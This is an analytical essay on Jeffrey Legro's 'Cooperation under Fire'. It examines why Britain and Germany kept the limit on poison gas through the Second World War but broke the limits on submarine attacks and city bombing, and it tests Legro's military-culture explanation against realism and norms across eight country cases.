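# Jeffrey Legro's Cooperation Under Fire: why limits on gas held in the Second World War and limits on bombing failed

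## The three limits on warfare and Legro's explanation

*Cooperation under Fire* (1995), by the American political scientist Jeffrey Legro, uses cases from the Second World War to study how enemies keep, or fail to keep, limits on the way they fight. Between the wars, governments had singled out three means of warfare as barbarous: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians from the air, and poison gas. In September 1939 Britain and Germany accepted limits on all three. The limit on submarine attacks broke down within weeks and the limit on bombing within a year. The limit on gas lasted the whole war, although both countries had prepared for gas warfare and many people expected it.

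Legro was an assistant professor at the University of Minnesota when he began to publish this work. The publisher's page for the e-book of *Cooperation under Fire* (2013) lists him as a professor of politics at the University of Virginia. Three of his articles also present parts of the book's argument. The earliest, *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), covers escalation that starts from accidents and leaves the wider pattern, including deliberate decisions to break a limit, to the book. *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step* (1996) sets out the general theory of how military bureaucracies shape what governments want. *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) measures how strong each of the three prohibitions was before the war.

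The three cases make a good comparison because they belong to one war between the same two enemies. As Legro points out, a difference in what was at stake therefore cannot explain why the limit on gas lasted and the other two did not. Governments also considered all three means of warfare militarily significant, so the limit on gas did not last simply because nobody thought the weapon worth having. One obvious possibility is that the rules themselves differed.

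### The rules as they stood in 1939

The submarine rule had the longest diplomatic history of the three. A treaty on submarines and gas signed at Washington in 1922 never took effect, according to the background note in lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936), a page of a Swedish legal database. The naval powers wrote a new version of the rule into Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930. The preamble of the 1936 agreement, reproduced in the Polish government's *Proces-Verbal*, states that some signatories had not ratified the 1930 treaty and that it would lapse at the end of the year, except for the part on submarines. So in November 1936 the powers signed a separate agreement, usually called the London Protocol, which repeated Article 22 word for word, according to lagen.nu.

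Article 22 required submarines to obey the same law as surface warships. No warship could sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the sea was calm enough, and land or another vessel close enough, for the people in them to be safe. To comply, a submarine had to give up its concealment, and it might be exposed to aircraft and other ships during the search.

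Britain sent the text to every power outside the 1930 treaty and invited them to join, a Foreign Office minister told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1938). The UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* lists 46 states as having accepted by January 1939, including Germany, which joined on 23 November 1936. India and the Irish Free State signed alongside the United Kingdom, bringing the total to 48.

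Air warfare had no treaty. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy, 1923* (1923), the Washington Conference of 1922 asked a commission of jurists whether existing law still adequately covered the new methods of attack, and the jurists met at The Hague that winter. The Red Cross reproduces their draft in *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923). The draft dealt first with military radio and then with bombing. No government ratified these rules, which prohibited bombing meant to terrorize civilians and allowed attacks only on military objectives such as troops, arms factories and military supply lines.

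Governments kept trying to restrict bombing. Legro found that in 1938 British officials even considered giving up the naval blockade, their most effective weapon at sea, in exchange for restrictions on air attack, but no agreement followed. On 1 September 1939, with German aircraft already over Poland, President Franklin Roosevelt appealed to the European powers to promise publicly not to bomb civilian populations or unfortified cities, provided their opponents did the same. Britain, France and Germany all agreed. The limit on bombing in 1939 therefore consisted of an unratified draft and an exchange of promises a few days old. It was also unclear exactly which people and cities were protected. Most governments regarded people who worked directly for the war effort as legitimate targets, and historians still dispute whether Warsaw and Rotterdam were "defended" cities when the Luftwaffe, the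 German air force, bombed them.

The limit on gas fell between the other two. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war, but states could still manufacture and store gas. Several states, including Britain and France, ratified with reservations that the prohibition would bind them only towards other parties and would cease to bind them towards an enemy if that enemy or its allies broke it. In practice, this turned the Protocol into a promise not to use gas first. Germany ratified without such reservations. The United States and Japan had signed but not ratified when the war began.

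The Protocol's recent record also gave little reason to trust it in 1939. Italy had used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, though both countries had accepted the Protocol, and Japan had used gas in China after invading in 1937.

### Which prohibition was strongest

Political scientists call a shared understanding of how states or soldiers ought to behave a norm, whether or not a treaty contains it. To say that a norm held because it was strong explains nothing if the only sign of its strength is that it held. In his 1997 article Legro tries to escape this circle by judging what he calls the robustness of a norm from features that an observer could have seen beforehand. He uses three criteria:

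- **Specificity** is how clearly the norm separates what it permits from what it forbids, and how well the parties understand the line.
- **Durability** is how long the norm has existed and how well it has survived violations.
- **Concordance** is how widely states accept it, in treaties and in what their diplomats say.

His overall ratings appear below beside what happened between Britain and Germany.

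| Means of warfare | Rule in 1939 | Robustness of the norm, as Legro rates it | How long the limit lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | London Protocol of 1936, accepted by 48 states | High | A few weeks |
| Poison gas | Geneva Protocol of 1925, with reservations | Medium | The whole war |
| Bombing of civilians | Unratified Hague draft of 1923 and the promises of September 1939 | Low | Less than a year |

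The limit on submarine warfare was the strongest of the three norms, and nearly every naval power had formally accepted it, but it broke first. Even the makeshift understanding about bombing lasted months longer. If a norm's robustness determined how long it held, the submarine limit should have outlasted the other two, and the bombing limit should have failed first.

The ratings are judgements that one can dispute. The London Protocol did not settle whether an armed merchant ship kept its protection, which is a serious gap in a rule about merchant ships in wartime. Someone who gave more weight to public revulsion might also rate the gas rule the strongest, though the violations in Ethiopia and China and the reservations count against that. But it is hard to read the prewar record as showing that the submarine rule was the weakest of the three, which is roughly what a theory based on norms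 alone would need.

### From a service's beliefs to a government's preference

Legro looks for the explanation inside the armed forces. His key term, organizational culture, comes from research on business, where scholars wanted to know why Japanese companies did so much better than Western ones with very similar formal structures. Many concluded that the difference lay in shared assumptions about how the organization should run itself and deal with the outside world. These assumptions can be powerful without being written down. Legro cites IBM, which had no dress policy, although a man who did not wear a dark suit and a white shirt put his career at risk. In an armed service, the most important assumptions concern the right way to fight. One navy may believe that battleships decide wars at sea, and another that the way to win is to sink the enemy's merchant ships.

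These beliefs shape a service long before any war. The service spends its money on the methods it believes in, writes its doctrine around them and trains its people to use them. It also promotes officers who share the outlook and sidelines those who do not, so the culture persists when commanders change. Over time the favoured methods become more practical than the neglected ones because the service has invested in developing them. Legro borrows the phrase "competency trap" for the way years of experience and investment can make a method look superior even when a better alternative exists.

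The same beliefs affect what a service learns. In peacetime, officers have little hard evidence about the next war, and they interpret what they get from exercises and intelligence in light of their own way of fighting. They tend to dismiss results that do not fit. The Royal Navy, for example, thought little of submarines and trusted its sonar, ASDIC, to find them. According to Legro, this low opinion of submarines was one reason the navy never tested ASDIC severely enough to discover its flaws.

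When war comes, political leaders can choose only among the options that the services have prepared. A cabinet that wants to bomb enemy cities needs suitable aircraft, trained crews and a plan of attack, and it cannot produce them in a week if its air force has spent fifteen years preparing to support the army. Leaders also depend on the services to tell them what each option would achieve and what the enemy is doing.

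Legro uses the term "organizational salience" for how far a bureaucracy can sway national decisions in this way. Salience is higher when the organization has a monopoly of expertise on the issue, when the issue is too complex for outsiders to follow easily, and when there is little time to decide. War tends to produce all three conditions. Few people outside the services know how to run a bombing campaign or a submarine patrol, the operations are intricate, and a minister who dislikes a plan may have only days to get it changed. In peacetime the same minister could consult other experts or wait. Military culture should therefore influence policy most during the fighting itself, even though one might expect the national interest to override a service's habits then.

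Legro proposes that a state tends to prefer restraint in using a weapon that is at odds with its military's way of fighting, and escalation when the weapon fits it. A state's preference here means the outcome its government wants, as distinct from what it ends up doing. Enemy behaviour and treaty law can still matter, but the culture of the service affects how a government responds to both.

The difference should be easiest to see after an accident or an ambiguous attack. If the weapon suits the military, Legro expects its officers to stress the enemy's guilt, urge the government to use the incident for propaganda, and point to the advantages of escalating. If it does not, he expects the state to treat the incident as an accident whatever the evidence, suppress information that might inflame the situation, and signal good will to the other side. It seems to follow that a single service that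 has built its plans around a forbidden weapon may be enough to end the limit, even if the other side wants to keep it.

Legro offers good evidence that geography did not dictate the Royal Navy's beliefs about submarines. An obvious objection to his explanation is that the navy's culture may simply have reflected strategy, since Britain lived by seaborne trade and its navy would naturally dislike a weapon that preyed on trade. Legro replies that until the late 1930s the navy's main expected opponent was Japan, an island country that was itself very vulnerable to attacks on its shipping. Britain could not afford the battleships for a Pacific war, yet the navy did not seriously consider blockading Japan with submarines, which were cheaper. Legro leaves the question of where the navy's beliefs came from largely outside the scope of the article. One of the reviews on the publisher's page identifies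 the origins of military preferences as a problem that the book leaves for others.

As with norms, there is also a risk of circular reasoning. If a researcher infers a navy's culture from its conduct in the war, the culture cannot then explain that conduct. Legro's evidence for what a service believed is supposed to come instead from its doctrine, internal correspondence, planning documents and exercises, along with interviews and memoirs. The interviews and memoirs are weaker evidence because officers often produced them after they knew how the war had gone. A large organization may also contain several cultures. Legro argues that one usually dominates in a hierarchy, but a researcher still has to judge which one.

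### The rival explanations

Legro contrasts his account with three others. Realism holds that states act on the balance of power and seek security or advantage over their rivals. It implies that a government will favour restraint where escalation would leave it worse off and escalation where it expects to gain. An explanation based on international norms implies that states keep to the prohibitions that are clearest, longest established and most widely accepted. What Legro calls traditional organization theory holds that all militaries want autonomy, resources and certainty, prefer the offensive, and so push to escalate once a war has begun.

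Realism is in one respect the hardest of these theories to displace, because war seems to be when states most need to attend to power and survival. The 1996 article therefore treats decisions about the use of force in war as "least likely" cases for a cultural theory, where it ought to do badly if it is wrong. Success in these cases is stronger evidence for the theory than success in explaining policy with less at stake.

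The 1994 article, which is about accidents, adds two ideas: friction and the security dilemma. Friction is the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's word for the confusion and bad luck that affect every military operation. If friction alone explains accidents, they occur more or less at random and are most likely where the fighting is intense and information is poor. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make its rival less secure. According to this idea, an accident is most dangerous when each side believes it must strike first or lose its weapons.

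Traditional organization theory is the closest to Legro's own, since both trace escalation to the armed services. It has some merit, because restraint can get soldiers killed and goes against the military principle of concentrating force. But it also implies that organizations with similar structures and tasks will behave alike, which Legro disputes. Britain and Germany both had submarine forces with practised routines for torpedoing ships, and the theory does not explain why the German navy made merchant shipping its main target while the British navy thought such a campaign beneath it.

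## Bombing, submarines and gas: how each service's beliefs shaped events

Of the three limits, the one on bombing has the fullest record of how a service's beliefs reached a cabinet. Britain began bombing German industry in May 1940, and Germany did not retaliate in kind for months. Legro attributes the difference to beliefs the two air forces had formed over the previous twenty years.

### The RAF and the Luftwaffe before the war

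After the First World War, the Royal Air Force taught its officers that the best way to win or prevent a war was a massive attack on the enemy's industry and on the will of its people. Hugh Trenchard, who led the service through the 1920s, thought the people's will was a much more important target than industry, and estimated that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect. Legro notes that Trenchard was known for keeping only officers who agreed with him. The RAF also opened its own staff and cadet colleges, which passed the doctrine on.

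Nobody had measured the ratio of 20 to 1. The historian Richard Overy (2014), in *The Bombers and the Bombed*, calls such claims unverifiable and traces part of the RAF's confidence to its work in the empire. There, a few light bombers could force a rebellious tribe to submit by destroying its camp and driving off its cattle. The crews flew low, in clear weather, against people who could hardly shoot back, and none of those conditions would hold over Germany. Yet in September 1941 Charles Portal, by then head of the RAF, described the bombing of Germany to Churchill as the same method on a much larger scale.

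The RAF's *War Manual* of 1935 called the bomb "the chief weapon of an air force". But in the service's own trials, which Overy describes, only about 3 percent of bombs dropped from high altitude by day were likely to hit their target. Edgar Ludlow-Hewitt, the head of Bomber Command, told the Air Ministry in August 1938 that an attempt to bomb Germany "might end in major disaster". Doubters within the RAF did not change its belief that bombing was the main purpose of an air force.

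Politicians changed what the RAF bought. In 1937 Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for the coordination of defence, told the RAF that its job was not to deliver a knockout blow but "to prevent the Germans from knocking us out". From then until the war, most of the money went to fighters, air defences and civil defence. Inskip's success fits Legro's view that outsiders can overrule a service more easily in peacetime, but it complicates his account of 1940. Legro argues that Churchill turned to strategic bombing partly because Britain was better prepared for it than for any other form of attack on Germany. By Overy's account, Britain had hardly prepared at all. It had a modest number of light and medium bombers, most of which could reach only the western edge of Germany, and their crews navigated at night by the stars. If investment had not made bombing practical, belief in bombing has to explain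 more of what followed.

The Luftwaffe was also an independent service, but it developed in a country where military thinking centered mainly on armies. Its plans consistently put destroying the enemy's air force first, supporting the army and navy second, and anything like strategic bombing third. Even its heavy bombers had to be able to dive, which made them worse at bombing distant industry. The historian Williamson Murray disagrees and sees a real commitment to strategic bombing in the Luftwaffe. Legro concedes that some of its officers held such views, but he denies that they ever dominated the service as their counterparts dominated the RAF.

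Overy, writing two decades later, supports Legro on this point, finding that only in Britain and the United States did the idea of an independent air offensive as a possibly decisive weapon take root between the wars. But he attributes this partly to circumstances outside the air forces. Both countries relied on navies and had seldom fielded large armies, and bombing offered a way to strike a distant enemy without another long land war and its heavy losses. Geography may therefore have shaped the RAF's beliefs more than it shaped the Royal Navy's low opinion of submarines.

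### The decision to bomb the Ruhr

On 7 May 1940 Churchill, then navy minister, warned the Cabinet against starting unrestricted air war because he thought Germany was stronger in the air. Three days later Germany attacked in the west and Churchill became prime minister. On 15 May the War Cabinet approved bombing the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region.

RAF leaders had lobbied for this since the invasion began. According to the military-history blog Weapons and Warfare, a weak source because it is anonymous, they were holding back eighteen of their twenty Wellington, Hampden and Whitley bomber squadrons for the Ruhr because they did not think the land battle could be decisive. According to the same blog, ministers considered the question alongside a French plea for more fighters, and refused to send the fighters.

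The Luftwaffe bombed Warsaw in September 1939 and Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, the day before the Cabinet's decision. On whether Germany provoked that decision, Legro answers that both cities may have counted as defended, in which case the raids broke no limit. History Hit's *A Necessary Evil?*, a popular account, calls the decision a direct response to the Rotterdam raid, which killed more than 800 civilians, although it dates the raid a day too early.

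A better explanation comes from British cabinet files. According to *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, a collection on war and civilians, they show that ministers acted because the Allied position on the ground was collapsing and Germany was about to occupy the French Channel coast. A chapter on German air doctrine in *Airpower in 20th Century* reaches the same conclusion in wording so similar that the two may not be independent. British bombers had also hit Mönchengladbach, just west of the Ruhr, on the night of 11 May, before the attack on Rotterdam. Legro thinks this raid may have been an accident and mentions another historian's suspicion that Bomber Command acted on its own authority.

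Both works also describe the decision of 15 May as carrying out a plan the RAF had formed long before. This suggests that the disaster in France explains why ministers changed their minds in eight days, and that RAF doctrine explains why they chose to bomb German industry while German columns were advancing through France.

Legro argues that Churchill's own faith in bombing resulted from the RAF's planning. At the end of the First World War, Churchill doubted that terrorizing civilians could bring victory, and in September 1939 he still doubted that aircraft would change the essentials of war. The RAF then lobbied for bombing and produced intelligence reports that claimed, on little evidence, large effects on German morale. By 8 July 1940 Churchill saw no way to defeat Hitler without an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack" by heavy bombers.

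The sequence fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. By July France had fallen and Britain had no army on the Continent, so Churchill might have chosen bombing even without air marshals to persuade him. Overy describes the early raids as one of the few visible ways Britain could strike its enemy, and as a signal to the occupied countries and the American public that it would keep fighting. Churchill also didn't always follow the airmen. The Allied bombing of Bulgaria in 1943 and 1944, meant to push it out of the war, was his idea, and the air commanders in the Mediterranean were reluctant because they expected it to achieve little.

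Germany did not immediately retaliate for the raids on the Ruhr, although its leaders knew about them from security service reports. Hitler reportedly attributed them to someone losing his head in the heat of the battle for France, or to the RAF acting without orders, though this account comes from a general's recollection after the war. The Luftwaffe spent the whole western campaign supporting the army's advance, except for four days in June when it attacked aircraft factories in Paris and fuel stores in Marseille.

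Legro overstates the case when he says that Germany simply ignored the raids. The chapter in *Airpower in 20th Century* notes that Hitler's directive of 24 May authorized air war on England once enough aircraft were free. The directive of 1 August, reproduced in WW2DB's *Führer Directive 17* (1940), ordered the Luftwaffe to overpower the British air force in the shortest possible time. Hitler kept for himself the decision on terror attacks as reprisals.

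Legro accepts that hopes of a negotiated peace partly explain this patience. He adds that they cannot explain why, after Britain had plainly refused to give in, the Luftwaffe's task was still to defeat the RAF and then assist an invasion. But any commander planning to cross the Channel would want to defeat the RAF first. The order of tasks fitted the Luftwaffe's habits and also made military sense, so it does not show whether habit or military sense mattered more.

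### London and Berlin

On the night of 24 August 1940, twelve German bombers sent to attack aircraft factories and oil refineries about twenty miles east of London overshot their targets and bombed London itself, although Hitler had forbidden attacks on the city. The damage was light, and Legro puts the number of dead at four. The next day Churchill called for retaliation, and the RAF sent about 100 bombers against Berlin. The reprisals that followed ended restraint in the air for the rest of the war.

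Churchill may have believed that the attack was deliberate. Legro doubts this, since nobody who meant to break so important a limit would have sent only a dozen aircraft. He also shows that Churchill had been asking about a raid on Berlin since 20 July, with 1 September as the planning date. But the July papers mention being able to answer an attack on London, so they could equally describe a contingency plan or a search for a pretext. The further claim that Britain knew of Hitler's ban from intercepted signals deserves little weight. It rests on one uncorroborated interview in a book by David Irving, whom an English court later found to have deliberately misrepresented historical evidence.

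Another explanation does not involve RAF doctrine. German attacks were wearing down Fighter Command, and the political scientist George Quester suggested that Churchill bombed Berlin to provoke Hitler into attacking London instead of the airfields. Hitler did turn to London, but Legro distrusts the theory, partly because it infers Churchill's motive from the result. He also finds little direct evidence for it and notes that Fighter Command was in much better condition on 24 August than two weeks later. Legro does not claim to have settled what moved Churchill. He argues only that the RAF had shaped the options. Britain could have used the same bombers against the German invasion fleet or in the battle for the Atlantic, but the RAF had argued for two decades that such tasks wasted them.

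The Luftwaffe bombed London heavily from 7 September 1940, and its campaign against British cities lasted into May 1941. An air force with an army's outlook thus carried out one of the first long bombing campaigns against cities once Hitler ordered it to. Legro's argument is better at explaining which side was eager to break the limits on bombing than how either side behaved after the other had broken them.

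### Submarines

Germany's navy was the one that wanted unrestricted submarine warfare, which the London Protocol forbade. But its U-boats sailed under strict orders to obey the protocol, because Hitler hoped to avoid a conflict with Britain and America and remembered the harm unrestricted attacks had done to Germany in the previous war. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, repeated the order by radio on 3 September 1939. That evening, 250 miles northwest of Ireland, the submarine *U-30* torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia*. Legro puts the death toll at 112, but most recent accounts put it at 117.

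The captain, Fritz-Julius Lemp, said the ship was zigzagging without lights and he took it for an armed cruiser. Legro rejects both details, pointing out that the evening was clear and that the U-boat came within about 800 yards, near enough to see that the ship had no guns. He thinks the crews' training, rather than any intent to sink a liner, explains the attack. Dönitz had revived the doctrine of attacking trade and taught his crews never to miss an opportunity, and they had so little practice in sparing protected ships that they needed written instructions on the eve of war. When the news reached Germany, Hitler and the head of the navy were sure no U-boat could be responsible, and only Dönitz thought one of his captains might well have done it.

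British submarine captains had similar orders. On 12 December 1939 HMS *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* at 2,000 yards, surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the rules required. A German aircraft then drove the submarine off. The captain reported that he had considered himself bound by international law. Legro's claim that the *Bremen* was in use as a troopship, and so was a lawful target, is doubtful because the liner was on its way home from Murmansk, where it had sheltered after war broke out.

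One liner on each side is a small sample, and by December every British captain knew of the outcry over the *Athenia*. Legro also cites the first British submarine accident, in which HMS *Triton* sank another British submarine, the *Oxley*. He argues that the British hit a submarine by mistake because their crews had trained to hunt submarines. A single case of friendly fire is weak evidence for this, though the parallel is neat.

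The German navy's conduct after the sinking of the *Athenia* is better evidence. Britain declared the sinking intentional and took defensive measures, some of which went against the spirit of the Protocol. U-boat officers used these measures to argue for unrestricted attacks on merchant ships. On 22 September a member of the naval staff proposed that the leadership tacitly approve sinking darkened ships in waters that only British vessels used, provided that captains wrote in their war diaries that they had mistaken the victims for warships. Dönitz testified at Nuremberg that the navy never issued such an order, but by October German submarines were attacking British shipping largely without restriction. Britain did not attack German shipping this way until the following spring.

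The German navy pressed for immediate escalation of submarine warfare when it had little to gain. Dönitz calculated that he needed 300 boats to defeat Britain. Germany had 26 ocean-going boats, and normally only a third could be on patrol at once. Escalating immediately offered a few easy sinkings before Britain organized its convoys but, in Legro's judgement, no significant strategic advantage. A government that weighed only the balance of forces could have waited until it had built enough boats.

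### Gas

Neither army had liked gas in the First World War. British officers resented the civilian chemists who came with it and the special privileges of the units that released it, and thought it complicated the battlefield. The interwar British army was a loose collection of traditional regiments that looked down on technical officers, and gas was a technical weapon. The Director of Artillery was responsible for it, and Legro writes that his gunners seemed to care more about their horses than their equipment. The army also had little money and no settled idea of where it would next fight, which held back a weapon whose effect depends on local weather and terrain.

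Gas was potentially more useful to the RAF, whose bombers could have dropped it on cities. But the army controlled its development, and the air staff lost interest when it seemed likely to take money from high explosive and incendiary bombs. In 1942 Hugh Dowding, who had led Fighter Command, drafted an article recommending mustard gas for air attacks on Germany, and the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the three services, made him remove the recommendation. They were still defending the conventional bomb load in 1944, when Churchill raised the use of gas. The RAF's case is telling because even the service most committed to attacking civilians objected to gas, preferring the bombs it already had.

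German commanders objected to gas for a different reason, which was that it didn't suit their plan to win by speed, with armoured units breaking through the front and encircling the enemy before it could recover. Gas had slowed their own troops in the First World War. Its equipment and munitions would clog the supply lines of a fast advance, and soldiers injured by it needed intensive care. Gas attacks also required central control, whereas the German army gave local commanders wide freedom in how they carried out orders.

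These attitudes mattered when gas was used. In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas, which killed and injured several Germans. The German command correctly assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, though Legro thinks they did so more from hope than from analysis. The German Foreign Ministry wanted to use the incident for propaganda, but Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, stopped it.

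In the summer of 1941, German units on the Soviet front sent in five reports of gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard burns. Their superiors decided that there was too little objective evidence, conceded that the Soviets might have dropped a single gas bomb, and did not pursue the matter. Their willingness to give the Soviets the benefit of the doubt is especially striking because Germany was then invading the Soviet Union and had shown little respect for the laws of war there.

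The British also played down reports of gas. Late in 1940 the commander in the Middle East heard that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia and suggested threatening retaliation. The War Office refused and ordered that any Italian gas attack receive no publicity. In 1942 the army ignored strong evidence that Japan was using gas in China, because a British response might bring gas attacks on India. Legro admits that this reason was strategic, but notes that the Chiefs of Staff still would not accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer in danger. Churchill was less cautious than the military, and when Stalin feared a German gas attack in 1942, he promised that the Allies would retaliate on the Soviet Union's behalf. The promise alarmed the Chiefs of Staff, who could not check a Soviet claim that Germany had used gas.

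Legro treats the gas release at Bari, in Italy, with too little care. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the harbour there and hit an American ship, the *John Harvey*, which was carrying 2,000 mustard bombs in case gas warfare began. The Allies censored the medical reports, and when they could no longer keep the secret they prepared a statement that they would use gas only if the enemy did so first. Legro writes that some 1,000 civilians died, many of them from the gas, but nobody reliably counted civilian gas deaths. The military figures are firmer, with doctors recording more than 600 mustard casualties, 83 of whom died. Legro contrasts the cover-up with Britain's response to the bombs on London, but the two cases are less alike than he suggests, because the gas at Bari was the Allies' own and they had a strong reason to hide it.

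In the other story, a German shell hit an Allied depot at Anzio and sent a cloud of gas towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his opponent that it was an accident, and the German officer believed him. Legro dates this to 1943, but the Allies did not land at Anzio until January 1944. His source is an account published in a 1968 book by Lord Ritchie-Calder, who directed political warfare at the Foreign Office during the war, so the story is better treated as an anecdote than as a documented case.

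The German documents from 1945 are stronger evidence. As the Reich collapsed, the high command gave chemical stocks priority for scarce transport so that an accidental release would not give the Allies a pretext. After an accident on 18 April contaminated the land for twenty kilometres around a depot, the high command proposed telling the Allies where the storage sites were. Hitler refused, but no gas attack followed.

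In these incidents the services exploited an accident if they wanted the weapon involved, and otherwise excused it. The amount of harm did not predict the response well. Britain bombed Berlin after four people died in London, while the German army explained away the burns of twelve of its own soldiers. Germany's punishments followed the same pattern. It sent the airmen who had strayed over London, against Hitler's orders, to the infantry, but gave only a minimal rebuke to Lemp, who had also disobeyed orders and had killed more than a hundred people.

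## Does culture explain the outcomes better than deterrence or the stigma on gas?

A long war has enough incidents to illustrate almost any theory, so Legro also tried a more systematic test. In his 1996 and 1997 articles, he compared eight cases, each pairing one country with one means of warfare, and asked which theory correctly predicted what each government wanted.

### The eight cases

The eight cases cover Britain and Germany for submarines, bombing and gas, plus the United States for submarines and the Soviet Union for gas. For the cultural explanation, Legro judged from prewar documents whether each weapon suited the service's way of fighting, and predicted escalation where it did and restraint where it did not. For the explanation based on norms, his ratings of the three prohibitions imply restraint for submarines, escalation for bombing and a mixed result for gas.

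| Case | The service's preferred way of fighting | Prediction from culture | Prediction from norms | What the government preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British submarines | Battleships | Restraint | Restraint | Restraint |
| German submarines | Attacks on trade | Escalation | Restraint | Escalation |
| American submarines | Battleships | Restraint | Restraint | Escalation |
| British bombing | Strategic bombing | Escalation | Escalation | Escalation |
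| German bombing | Defeating the enemy air force and supporting the army | Restraint | Escalation | Restraint |
| British gas | Conventional weapons and traditional regiments | Restraint | Mixed | Restraint |
| German gas | Fast armoured advance | Restraint | Mixed | Restraint |
| Soviet gas | Large ground offensives | Restraint | Mixed | Restraint |

The last column records what governments preferred, because what they did also depended on the enemy. A government can want a limit to last and still cross it once the other side has done so. Germany therefore counts as preferring restraint in bombing, even though it later bombed London for months. The "two-step" in the 1996 article's title refers to states first forming preferences and then reacting to one another.

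This is a sensible way to study the origins of a policy, but it makes the test harder to check. It is easy to establish when a city was bombed, but a historian has to interpret a cabinet's papers to establish what it wanted. Those papers often record the advice of the armed services whose influence is in question.

Culture correctly predicts seven of the eight preferences. Norms score 3.5 in the 1997 article, where each mixed prediction about gas counts as half a success. Realism correctly predicts three, based on a count from a figure in the 1996 article.

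### How firm the scores are

The recounts that follow are not Legro's. Governments preferred restraint in five of the eight cases, so always guessing "restraint", with no knowledge of the armed services, would be right five times. Culture improves on this guess only for British bombing and German submarines. In the other six cases it makes the same prediction as the guess, and one of those predictions is wrong.

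If someone picked two of the eight cases at random and labelled them "escalation", the chance that both would be among the three real escalations is 3 in 28, or about 11 percent. That is fairly low, but the calculation treats the cases as independent. They were not, because Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union were all watching each other for signs of gas.

The score also depends on how each service's culture is described. The RAF is an easy case because its own manual named the bomb as its main weapon. The German navy is harder. Plan Z, the building programme that Hitler approved in January 1939, gave priority to battleships, so a researcher who judged the navy's culture by its budget might predict little interest in submarines. Legro can answer that the big ships were also meant for attacking trade, and that the U-boat arm had trained for little else. If Williamson Murray is right that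 the Luftwaffe was committed to strategic bombing, another of culture's correct predictions becomes wrong. If both objections are right, culture scores five, the same as the constant guess.

The score for norms varies even more with how predictions are counted. Norms score two if a mixed prediction counts as a failure, and five if "medium" robustness is enough to predict restraint. Realism also rises from three to five if fear of retaliation counts as predicting British and German restraint on gas, which Legro's figure treats as failures for realism. He has some grounds for this, because each country could have gained from using gas at some point, Britain against an invasion in 1940 and Germany on the crowded Normandy beaches in 1944. But many realists would say that a state has an excellent reason to hold back when its population is vulnerable and its enemy can retaliate.

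If Legro's descriptions of the services are right, culture leads by seven to five even on the counts most generous to its rivals. Those descriptions matter far more than the score, and so does the evidence that beliefs influenced governments, which a score cannot measure.

### American submarines after Pearl Harbor

Culture fails to explain only one case, American submarine warfare against Japan, and norms fail to explain it too. The United States had accepted the submarine rule in 1930 and again in 1936. Its navy expected to decide a war with Japan in a great battle between battleships, and it trained submarines to scout for the fleet and attack warships. Within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant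 tonnage that Japan lost in the war.

Realism explains this easily. The attack sank or damaged all eight battleships in the harbour, so the navy had temporarily lost the weapon it preferred. The submarines there were untouched, and they were well suited to exploiting Japan's greatest weakness, its dependence on shipping to feed its people and supply its industry.

A severe shock can change a military culture, but the change may take decades. In *The Culture of Military Organizations*, Mansoor and Murray write that such cultures change slowly except after severe trauma, and they warn that even a catastrophic defeat may leave a culture intact. Their example of successful change is the Royal Navy, whose leaders were so humiliated by its performance at the Battle of Jutland in 1916 that they set about reforming it. The improvement showed in the Second World War, more than twenty years later.

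The American navy also kept some of its old habits after the order. Many submarine captains had learned in peacetime exercises to attack cautiously from deep water, and the navy replaced nearly a third of them in 1942 because they sank too little. The navy did not correct the main defects in its standard torpedo until late 1943. In *Execute against Japan*, the naval historian Joel Holwitt (2009) traces the decision to planning in 1941, before the attack, and finds that Stark had already told the commander of the Asiatic Fleet to expect such an order.

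The navy's leaders chose a policy that their service's culture did not favour, and the culture changed to fit it afterwards. This is a bigger problem for Legro's theory than a rapid change of culture would be. The theory allows culture to change slowly, but it also holds that a service's established beliefs influence policy most in wartime. Here a clear strategic advantage outweighed those beliefs before the fighting had properly begun.

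The case also bears on a wider dispute over whether culture or realism better explains how states behave in security matters, which Duffield, Farrell and colleagues (1999) debated in a series of letters, *Isms and Schisms*. John Duffield, who defended culture, argued that its independent influence should be clearest when outside conditions change. He saw that influence in Germany and Japan, whose security policies changed much less after the Cold War than many realists had expected. By the same test, the American navy in 1941 is evidence against the cultural explanation.

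### Two decisions about Japan

None of the eight cases covers the American bombing of Japan or the American decision not to use gas there. Leaving out the bombing is defensible, since the limits on bombing had collapsed in Europe before the United States entered the war and Washington had little left to preserve. The case would still be informative, because it shows how much a cultural explanation depends on how detailed the description of the culture is.

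The American air force, then part of the army, believed in strategic bombing as firmly as the RAF did. If that belief defines its culture, then culture correctly predicts escalation. But the Americans also believed in bombing particular factories by daylight, and took pride in this. High-level attacks on factories achieved little in Japan's strong winds and thick cloud, so on the night of 9 March 1945 General Curtis LeMay sent more than 300 bombers over Tokyo at low altitude with incendiaries. The fires killed at least 80,000 people. Culture doesn't explain this raid if it means a commitment to precision bombing, because LeMay abandoned precision when it stopped working.

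Deterrence would have more trouble explaining why the United States did not use gas against Japan. Japan could not reach American cities with gas in any quantity, the Geneva Protocol did not bind the United States, and an invasion of Japan was expected to bring very heavy losses. In late May 1945, after Germany's defeat, the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, raised the possibility of using gas against isolated Japanese positions, but the idea was not adopted. President Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 not to use gas first, and this remained policy after he died in April 1945.

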